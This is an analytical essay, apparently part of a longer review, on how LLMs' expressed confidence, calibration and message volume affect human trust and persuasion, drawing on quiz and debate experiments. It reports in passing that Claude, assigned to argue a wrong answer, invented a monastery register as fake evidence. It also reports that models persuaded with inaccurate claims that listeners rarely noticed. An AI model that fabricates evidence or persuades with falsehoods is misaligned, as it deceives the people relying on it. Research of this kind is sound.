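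| What the user does | Always-sure assistant | Selective assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all ten answers | 7 right | 7 right |
| Accepts the sure answers and tosses a coin for the rest | 7 right | 8 right on average |
| Looks up four answers, starting with the unsure ones | 8.2 right on average | 10 right |
| Bets only on sure answers, winning £1 if right and losing £2 if wrong | Wins £1 | Wins £6 |

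The hedges help a user who has an alternative to accepting the answer, such as looking things up or not acting at all, but not a user who accepts every answer anyway.

Researchers measure the difference between such assistants in two ways. To measure calibration, they group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If "sure" means 100% and "unsure" means 50%, the always-sure assistant has a calibration error of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The selective assistant's is

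0.6 × |1 − 1| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.25| = 0.1

To measure discrimination, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The always-sure assistant ties on all of them and scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. The selective assistant gives the right answer higher confidence in 18 pairs and ties in three, so it scores

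(18 + 1.5) / 21 ≈ 0.93

An assistant that sounded 70% sure of all ten answers would have no calibration error, but its discrimination would be 0.5. Discrimination is therefore more useful to someone deciding which answers to accept.

### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* applied both measures to models and to the people reading their answers. The 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's internal confidence.

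People were less well calibrated than the models and also worse at telling which answers were right. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 for discrimination, while people's estimates, based on the models' default explanations, scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Mark Steyvers, the lead author, calls these two shortfalls the "calibration gap" and the "discrimination gap" in an announcement by UC Irvine (2025).

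The calibration gap may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions to cover every level of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would look overconfident in this test even if their trust was reasonable elsewhere. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because it depends on whether people trust right answers more than wrong ones, not on how much they trust answers overall.

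In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. For all three models, people's estimates rose with each step up in expressed confidence. But the explanations sometimes differed in content as well as tone. For a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the long unsure version added a reason for doubt, that the carts might be moving in different directions. The shortest versions avoided this problem because they contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

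Longer explanations also made people more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest). The researchers interpret this as people reading shallowly and taking length as a cue. The long explanations presumably also contained more claims, so claim density could account for the result too.

The researchers then asked what would happen if a model's wording followed its internal confidence. From the existing ratings, they kept only those where the tone matched the model's confidence, such as an unsure explanation for an answer in which the model had little confidence. Both gaps were clearly smaller than with the default explanations. This may underestimate the benefit, since participants had seen tones assigned without regard to the model's confidence and had no reason to think that tone was informative.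 On the other hand, the researchers chose the cut-offs between tones to suit the data, though they report that the exact cut-offs made little difference.

Better-matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. They had nothing better to go on than the model's answers, which they picked 82% of the time. When they picked a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

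The researchers measured people's belief that an answer was right, which is closer to persuasion than a credibility rating is. But they didn't record what people believed before seeing the answer, and the models' explanations of their answers weren't meant to persuade anyone.

### Moderate confidence and credibility

A more confident text is not always more credible. In the second study of *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight that had the same factual content but differed in assertiveness. The most hedged used words like "speculative", and the most assertive called its claims a "mathematical fact". Each text then passed through a chain of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each told to share the important parts with the next. The originals scored from 2.4 to 7.2 for assertiveness on a scale from 0 to 10. By the end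 of the chain, all ten scored close to 4.4.

About 200 people then read one hedged text and one assertive text. Some read the originals of both, and the rest read both as they were after the chain. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Hedged, original | Hedged, after chain | Assertive, original | Assertive, after chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
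| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Level of confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Would share | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

The chain made both texts seem more credible and convincing. It also made people more willing to share them, but not more willing to use sweeteners. For the hedged text, willingness to use sweeteners may have fallen (p = 0.06). Whether people use sweeteners also depends on taste and habit, which a text of about 60 words is unlikely to change.

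Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the chain made the texts sound more authoritative whatever their original tone, but by their own measure, the assertive texts became less assertive. A simpler explanation is that people preferred moderate confidence to either extreme, since they found neither original's level of confidence particularly appropriate. The models may also have improved the writing in other ways, so we can't attribute the preference to tone alone.

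Comparing the two originals comes closer to isolating the effect of tone. Readers rated the assertive one less credible than the hedged one but more convincing, and they were more willing to use sweeteners after reading it. Ghafouri and Ferrara don't report whether these differences are significant. If they are real, sounding too sure can make a writer less credible but the message more effective.

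### When people learn whether the model was right

Calibration should start to help once people find out which answers were right. The Bayesian listener from the discussion of theories can illustrate this with the two assistants. He again starts with even odds that an assistant is reliable (right in 90% of its confident answers and 60% of its hedged ones) or an overclaimer (right in 60% and 50%), so he gives confident answers a 75% chance of being right and hedged ones 55%. Across ten answers, that averages 75% for the always-sure assistant and 67% for the selective one, so the always-sure assistant seems more credible at first.

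Then he learns that the same seven answers were right in both cases. The chance that the always-sure assistant is reliable falls from 50% to

(0.9⁷ × 0.1³) / (0.9⁷ × 0.1³ + 0.6⁷ × 0.4³) ≈ 21%

The same calculation gives about 87% for the selective assistant, because all its confident answers were right. He will be 66% sure of the next confident answer from the always-sure assistant and 86% sure of the next one from the selective assistant. Even if the selective assistant keeps hedging four answers in ten, he will now be 75% sure of its answers on average, so he believes each assistant about as much as he believed the other before.

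People can learn to use a model's confidence in this way if feedback is frequent. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people play 50 rounds of a game with a simulated AI. In each round, people watched moving dots for a second, then saw which colour the AI said had the most dots and how confident it was, from 0% to 100%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the outcome. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time for everyone. The table shows how often people judged it correctly.

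| The AI's confidence | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that it was higher for wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

In the early rounds, people accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the end they accepted only 19%. Most had learned that when this AI expressed about 75% confidence, its answer had no more than an even chance of being right. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn to read, and 44% of the people who faced it never did.

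Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the user's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the user's general trust in the AI, and w is how much the user responds to differences in its confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how far the outcome was from the user's estimate. At the start, the average user took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about 65%. A user who notices that the AI is overconfident can correct for it by lowering b.

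This correction wouldn't work for an assistant that always sounds equally sure. Because its c is constant, the user can only lower trust in all its answers, right or wrong. Feedback can therefore make up for poor calibration, but not for a lack of discrimination between right and wrong answers. An overconfident persuader that sounds less sure of doubtful claims might keep much of its influence over people who check, whereas one that sounds certain of everything gives them no reason to believe one claim over another.

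The game measured whether players could tell when the AI was right, not whether it persuaded them. The AI gave numbers without arguments, and the players had no opinions to defend. A user who finds out whether the AI was right only a few times a month would also learn much more slowly than the players did.

Other experiments with repeated rounds measured trust or reliance. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five miscalibrated answers lowered people's trust in later rounds, especially when the AI had been confident and wrong. This resembles the witness experiments, in which a mistake hurt a confident witness most. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Radensky and colleagues in which a conversational music recommender gained the most trust when its expressed confidence was accurate.

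*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more persuasive wording didn't increase people's reliance on a model's predictions. The 320 participants saw predictions by GPT-4o, such as whether a student would pass a course, and learned after each of 20 rounds whether their own decision was correct. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but not significantly more often with an extremely persuasive one than with none. No kind of explanation made their decisions more accurate, partly because explanations also led people to follow more of the wrong predictions.

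However, the extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so confidence wasn't the only thing that varied. The tone also didn't depend on how likely the prediction was to be right, so the experiment can't show whether calibrated confidence would have done better.

Jones and colleagues measured persuasion over repeated conversations, with and without feedback, but they varied how often the model was right, not how sure it sounded. In the first experiment, where everyone got feedback, a model that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 95% of people in the last one, while one that had been right in two persuaded 80%. That gap could be due to chance, but people's confidence moved significantly further towards the more accurate model's answer (48 points, against 30).

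Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out trusting a model and lose trust when they see it make mistakes. If so, calibration may help a persuader more by preserving trust when some of its claims turn out to be false than by building trust in the first place. They also cite work by Pescetelli and Yeung, who found that without feedback, people tend to trust advisers who confidently agree with them. This is risky because agreement is a useful guide only if people were right to begin with.

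### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a calibrated model persuades people better than one that always sounds sure, once people can see the model's track record. To test this, researchers could have people discuss ten factual questions with a model that argues for a particular answer to each, and measure their belief in that answer before and after every conversation. A control group would chat about something else.

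Experiments should show every participant the same answers and arguments and change only the expressions of confidence. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) provides a method for this. It randomly swapped in words such as "might", "likely" or "definitely", whether or not the text contained an error, and checked that the versions didn't differ in features such as length.

One group would talk with a model that always sounded sure, and another with a model that hedged the answers most likely to be wrong. A third group would talk with a model that hedged just as often, but at random. Without this third group, researchers couldn't tell whether people valued well-placed hedges or just liked a modest tone. Half of each group would learn the correct answer after every conversation.

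Existing designs would need some changes to test persuasion. The calibrated assistant in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) states a confidence between 50% and 95% and is right at exactly the rate it states. The overconfident one uses the same range but is right less often. For example, when it states 80%, it is right 70% of the time on average. Overall, the calibrated assistant is right about 73% of the time and the overconfident one 65%, so people might prefer the calibrated assistant just because it is more accurate. Researchers should instead keep the answers fixed and raise the stated confidence.

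In an eleventh conversation, the model would sound equally sure in every group, so any difference in persuasion would come from its earlier record. The researchers would also need to add up belief change over the first ten conversations, because hedging makes a model somewhat less persuasive each time. The always-sure model should be more persuasive without feedback, but with feedback the model with well-placed hedges should catch up and eventually overtake it. If the hedging model earned higher credibility ratings but never became more persuasive, that would match the result of Sah and colleagues, whose confident but inaccurate adviser lost credibility without clearly losing influence.

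The eleventh conversation could also be about a matter of opinion, such as whether a town should charge for parking. That would test whether a good record on facts makes people more willing to accept a model's opinions.

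## Contests between models and human persuaders

In two large contests, language models did better than people who earned money by persuading, and the researchers compared what each side had written to find out why. Liu and colleagues suggest that their model won partly by sounding more certain. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from their 2026 experiments that theirs won by making more factual claims.

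### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu and colleagues ran their quiz in February 2025 with 888 Americans, who answered ten questions alone, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Some questions tested general knowledge, some asked for short-term forecasts, and others paired a true answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilisation lacked writing. The 50 most successful human persuaders and the most accurate quiz takers each earned an extra £10.

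| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer, all questions | – | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Chose it when it was right | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Chose it when it was wrong | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Answered correctly when the persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Answered correctly when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
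| Average confidence in their own answers | 66.5% | 75.3% | 78.9% |

(Compliance and accuracy don't add up to 100% because, for forecasts, persuaders knew only the recent trend and not the outcome.)

Persuaders were assigned sides at random, so one with no influence would have won about 50% compliance overall. Measured against that baseline, Claude shifted about 17.5 answers in every hundred and the human persuaders about 10. Claude's lead was larger when the persuaders argued for wrong answers, but this may be because most people already knew the right ones. When the very easy questions were excluded, its lead for right answers was small enough to be due to chance.

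Talking with Claude also made people more confident but not more accurate. Averaged over both kinds of question, they got about 69% right, slightly less than people who worked alone, yet their confidence was 12 points higher.

Claude's instructions covered errors and style as well as confidence, telling it to write casually, sometimes leave out punctuation or make typos, and adapt to its partner's tone. Its lead therefore didn't depend on perfect spelling. Nobody tested a version that didn't adapt, so the quiz can't show whether adapting helped. Claude still wrote very differently from the human persuaders in some ways. By one standard formula, its messages required about eight years of schooling to read, while theirs required three and a half.

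### Maximizers and message length

Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to test five features of the persuaders' wording. Claude's lead was about 8 points in these statistical models. The table shows how many of those points each feature seemed to account for, first alone and then with all five in one model.

| Feature | Claude compared with people | Points of the lead, alone | Points of the lead, jointly |
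|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizers | More | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Boosters | Fewer | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hedges | Fewer | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Positive tone | About the same | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Length | About 620 more words per quiz | 6.5 | 4.8 |

Only maximizers were significant in the joint model. This is the basis for the suggestion that Claude won partly through "extremely confident claims".

The estimate for length is more than three times as large, however. It missed significance because it was so imprecise, with a margin of error from −1.4 to 10.9 points. This is probably because Claude nearly always wrote far more than the human persuaders did, averaging 70 words per question to their 14, which leaves few cases where the analysis can separate the effect of length from that of everything else about Claude. The quiz is therefore weak evidence against length, which may well have mattered more than maximizers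 did.

The 1.5-point gain in compliance attributed to maximizers also looks too large for so few words. Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than people did and wrote about 700 words per quiz, so it used roughly one more maximizer, such as "totally", per quiz than a person writing the same amount would have. Maximizers therefore probably do stand in for something unmeasured, as Liu and colleagues warn.

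The word lists also miss a lot and can produce false matches. The list of eight maximizers omits "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the printed examples ("this is definitely The Scream"). The list of boosters includes "right", so Claude's directions for finding New Zealand on a map, "down and to the right", would count as a sign of conviction.

A second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, further weakens the case for maximizers. DeepSeek used more of them than Claude. On the questions that both models faced, compliance was 62.6% for DeepSeek, 67.2% for Claude and 59.3% for the human persuaders, and DeepSeek's lead over the humans could be due to chance. The mediation analysis estimated that DeepSeek's wording increased compliance, but that something unmeasured cancelled out the gain. DeepSeek's messages were shorter than Claude's, at 51 words per question, so the three persuaders rank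 in the same order by message length as by compliance, but not by maximizer use. With only three persuaders, that match could easily be a coincidence.

### After a confident mistake

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point per question, leaving about 4 points by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Compliance with human persuaders didn't change over the quiz.

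Quiz takers learned the correct answers only at the end, so during the quiz they could tell that a persuader was wrong only if they already knew the answer. Liu and colleagues looked for cases where a quiz taker stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. After such a case, compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% with Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% with DeepSeek, but only from 60.0% to 59.1% with human persuaders.

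The presumption of calibration predicts this result if the models sounded surer than the people did. People who catch mistakes may simply know more and would have complied less anyway, but that can't fully explain the fall, because it should have produced one with human persuaders too. Repetition may also have made people wary. Another version of Claude counted repeated turns of phrase in the conversations and found 5.3 kinds for Claude and 3.1 for people. Nobody checked whether the fall was steeper when Claude had sounded especially sure, which would test the calibration explanation directly.

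People followed Claude less often after it was caught, but still about as often as they followed a human persuader.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Fourteen words per question is a short argument, so the quiz result may reflect people's lack of effort more than Claude's writing ability. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much more demanding test between October 2025 and May 2026, with four experiments, 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, people discussed ten British policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes with either a human persuader or one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had.

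The researchers gave the human side every advantage they could think of. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

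| Persuaders | Number of people | Persuasive effect, in points | Models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the models' average.

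For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the model and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They went on to write longer messages with more claims, but their gain of 1.0 point could be chance. (The models' lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the researchers compared debaters only with models in the same experiment. The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools the experiments.)

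In the donation experiment, where people could give up to £1 to Save the Children, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. People also found Claude more empathetic than the canvassers.

### Models at human length and speed

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while models sent 294 words in under a second. To test whether length and speed affected persuasiveness, Hackenburg and colleagues had some of the models write messages about as long as the debaters' and delayed each one by about 92 seconds. These constrained models were 4.2 points less persuasive than unconstrained ones and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6).

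The constraint also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the constraint mainly removed information.

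The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, and it predicted the effect about as well among the human groups alone. In a statistical model that included both, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. After the researchers adjusted for the logarithm of the number of claims, people were only 0.9 points less persuasive than unconstrained language models, a difference that could be due to chance.

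The logarithm means that each further claim adds less than the one before, which seems right. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, so they must have made about 3 before coaching and 4.6 after. Before coaching, the models therefore made about 34 more claims than the debaters. At the 0.30 points per claim in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 political study, those extra claims would have added about 10 points, roughly twice the models' actual lead.

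But the number of claims doesn't explain the tie. The constrained models still made about 12 claims, well over twice as many as the coached debaters. Suppose the constraint cost the models 4.2 points only because their claims fell from 37 to 12. On the same logarithmic scale, the constrained models should then have beaten the coached debaters by

4.2 × ln(12 / 4.6) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 3.6 points

which is well outside the margin of error. So either the delay or the shorter messages did some of the damage, or the debaters got more out of each claim, perhaps because they had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers included the constrained models in the adjusted comparison, people came out 1.4 points *more* persuasive than models that made the same number of claims, though this narrowly missed significance.

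Nobody randomised the number of claims, so knowledge of the subject could explain both the number of claims and the persuasion, as with the replies on ChangeMyView.

### False claims and plain statements

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people who heard more inaccurate claims felt that they had learned just as much. People rarely seem to have noticed the inaccuracies, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.05 between false claims and suspicions of lying. In a single conversation about policy, avoiding errors that listeners wouldn't notice apparently didn't make a persuader more convincing. Avoiding errors also can't explain the models' lead, since some of the models were far less accurate than the human persuaders.

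Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for all three did not shrink the models' lead. These results also count against the idea that models win by sounding emphatic.

That result covers only emphatic words, which are one way to express confidence. The sentence "A small charge frees up spaces" contains no hedge, booster or maximizer, yet it sounds quite sure. A message of thirty such statements might seem very confident to a reader without containing a word from any of the lists. To rule out confidence as an explanation, researchers would have to ask readers how sure each persuader sounded, or reword the models' messages to sound less sure and test whether they persuade less.

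### Whether the two contests disagree

The findings on maximizers (words like "totally") conflict, but the contests differed enough that each finding could be right for its own setting. Liu and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be brief and casual. Hackenburg and colleagues told newer models to argue with information, which leaves less need for maximizers. The human persuaders also differed, and trained debaters may use more emphatic language than people chatting about a quiz.

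The subject probably matters most. If a quiz taker has no idea whether Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, an adviser's certainty is a useful sign that the adviser knows. Certainty is a poorer guide to whether Britain should adopt a policy, because people on both sides can be sure. The confidence heuristic should therefore work better in a quiz than in a political argument. This would plausibly reconcile the findings, but neither contest tested it.

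The contests agree more closely on length. In both, models wrote about five times as much as people, measured per question in the quiz and per message in the debates. Liu and colleagues did not count claims, but their examples suggest that Claude made many even in short messages. When it had to convince someone that Luther was the reformer's first name, it invented a monastery register that listed him as "Brother Luther". A human persuader with the same task just said it was true. Claude's reply contains both more information and more apparent certainty, and their effects can't be separated in the quiz.

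The amount of information is a better candidate than maximizers for a single explanation of both contests. It fits the order of the three persuaders in the quiz and nearly all of the groups in the debates, whereas the use of maximizers doesn't fit the results for DeepSeek or the newer models. But the only randomised evidence for the role of information comes from the constrained condition, and the constraint changed length, speed and claims together.

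Separating the effects of speed, length and number of claims would take a few more conditions. Some models could send short messages instantly, and others could send long messages after a delay. A third group could write at full length but make only a few claims, filling the space with explanation. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, the third group should do about as badly as the fully constrained models, and the delay alone should make no difference.

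### Arguing less with a machine

The delay might matter because it makes people's partner seem more human, and people may argue harder with a human. The constrained models seemed more human by 7.5 points out of 100.

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments conducted with Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against the person's view, but the researchers told some people they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with another participant. Those who thought it was an AI disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were persuaded more.

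Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change a machine's mind. In pilot studies, many described an AI's position as fixed in advance or thought it couldn't really hold an opinion. Arguing back makes people think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so a person who doesn't bother to argue is easier to persuade.

Three variations support this explanation. The advantage of the AI label shrank when the researchers said the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when people got a one-way message. Tomaino's account includes no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much of a model's lead could come from people arguing less.

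Other evidence, from debates between people and GPT-4, is mixed. According to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, GPT-4 did better than a human opponent in 64.4% of the cases that weren't ties, though only when it had personal information about the other person. Reason reports that people agreed more with opponents they believed to be AI. The researchers suggested that losing to a machine hurts the ego less, but people who have just changed their minds may also be quicker to decide that their opponent was a machine.

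Experiments on factual beliefs found no such effect of the label. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* describes one in which everyone talked with GPT-4o, but some thought their partner was a human expert or a layperson. GPT-4o persuaded people whoever they thought they were talking to. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that this holds for conspiracy theories too. Perhaps people argue less about facts with anyone who seems well informed, but have their own opinions about exercise.

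The label doesn't seem to have mattered in the quiz either. About half of the people with a human persuader thought it was an AI, and they complied about as often as the rest, though Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison had little statistical power. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. However, Eder and colleagues found that people can still be persuaded by a chatbot they dislike.

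Even if the label makes no difference, long and rapid messages may leave people less chance to object, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues raise themselves. With the constraint, people spent nearly ten minutes of a conversation waiting for replies, which gave them plenty of time to think of a counter-argument.

### Ten months later, and outside the experiment

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the same policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The models were still 1.5 points ahead. In the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

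If the models had persuaded people mainly by overwhelming them with cues, their effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' did. But about a seventh of the models' effect remained, at least as large a share as remained of the human effect. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the remaining human effect was so uncertain that it could have been as high as 1.9 points, about a quarter of its original size.

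Most people never have conversations like the ones in these experiments. Participants were paid to spend a quarter of an hour reading a stranger's case for a policy, and on most days they would close the window. The Spokesman-Review quotes Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, who expects it to be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots" outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, agrees that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

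People's choice of candidate also seems harder to change than their views on a policy. Scientific American describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Their preference moved by a couple of points out of 100, which the researchers said was still more than one would expect from a campaign advertisement.

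Repeated conversations could make a model's influence larger or smaller than these figures. A chatbot that someone uses every day can return to a subject before the effect of an earlier conversation has faded. But Claude's lead in the quiz shrank as people caught it arguing for wrong answers, and a daily user has many more chances to catch a chatbot misleading them. The quiz overstates how much influence a chatbot would lose this way, because Claude had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

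Human persuaders might also do better in ordinary life than in these debates, which barred them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited. A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster than that. If the models won because they could deliver more information, the gap should be narrower when people argue face to face, or when the persuader is a friend whose judgement the listener already trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test either situation.
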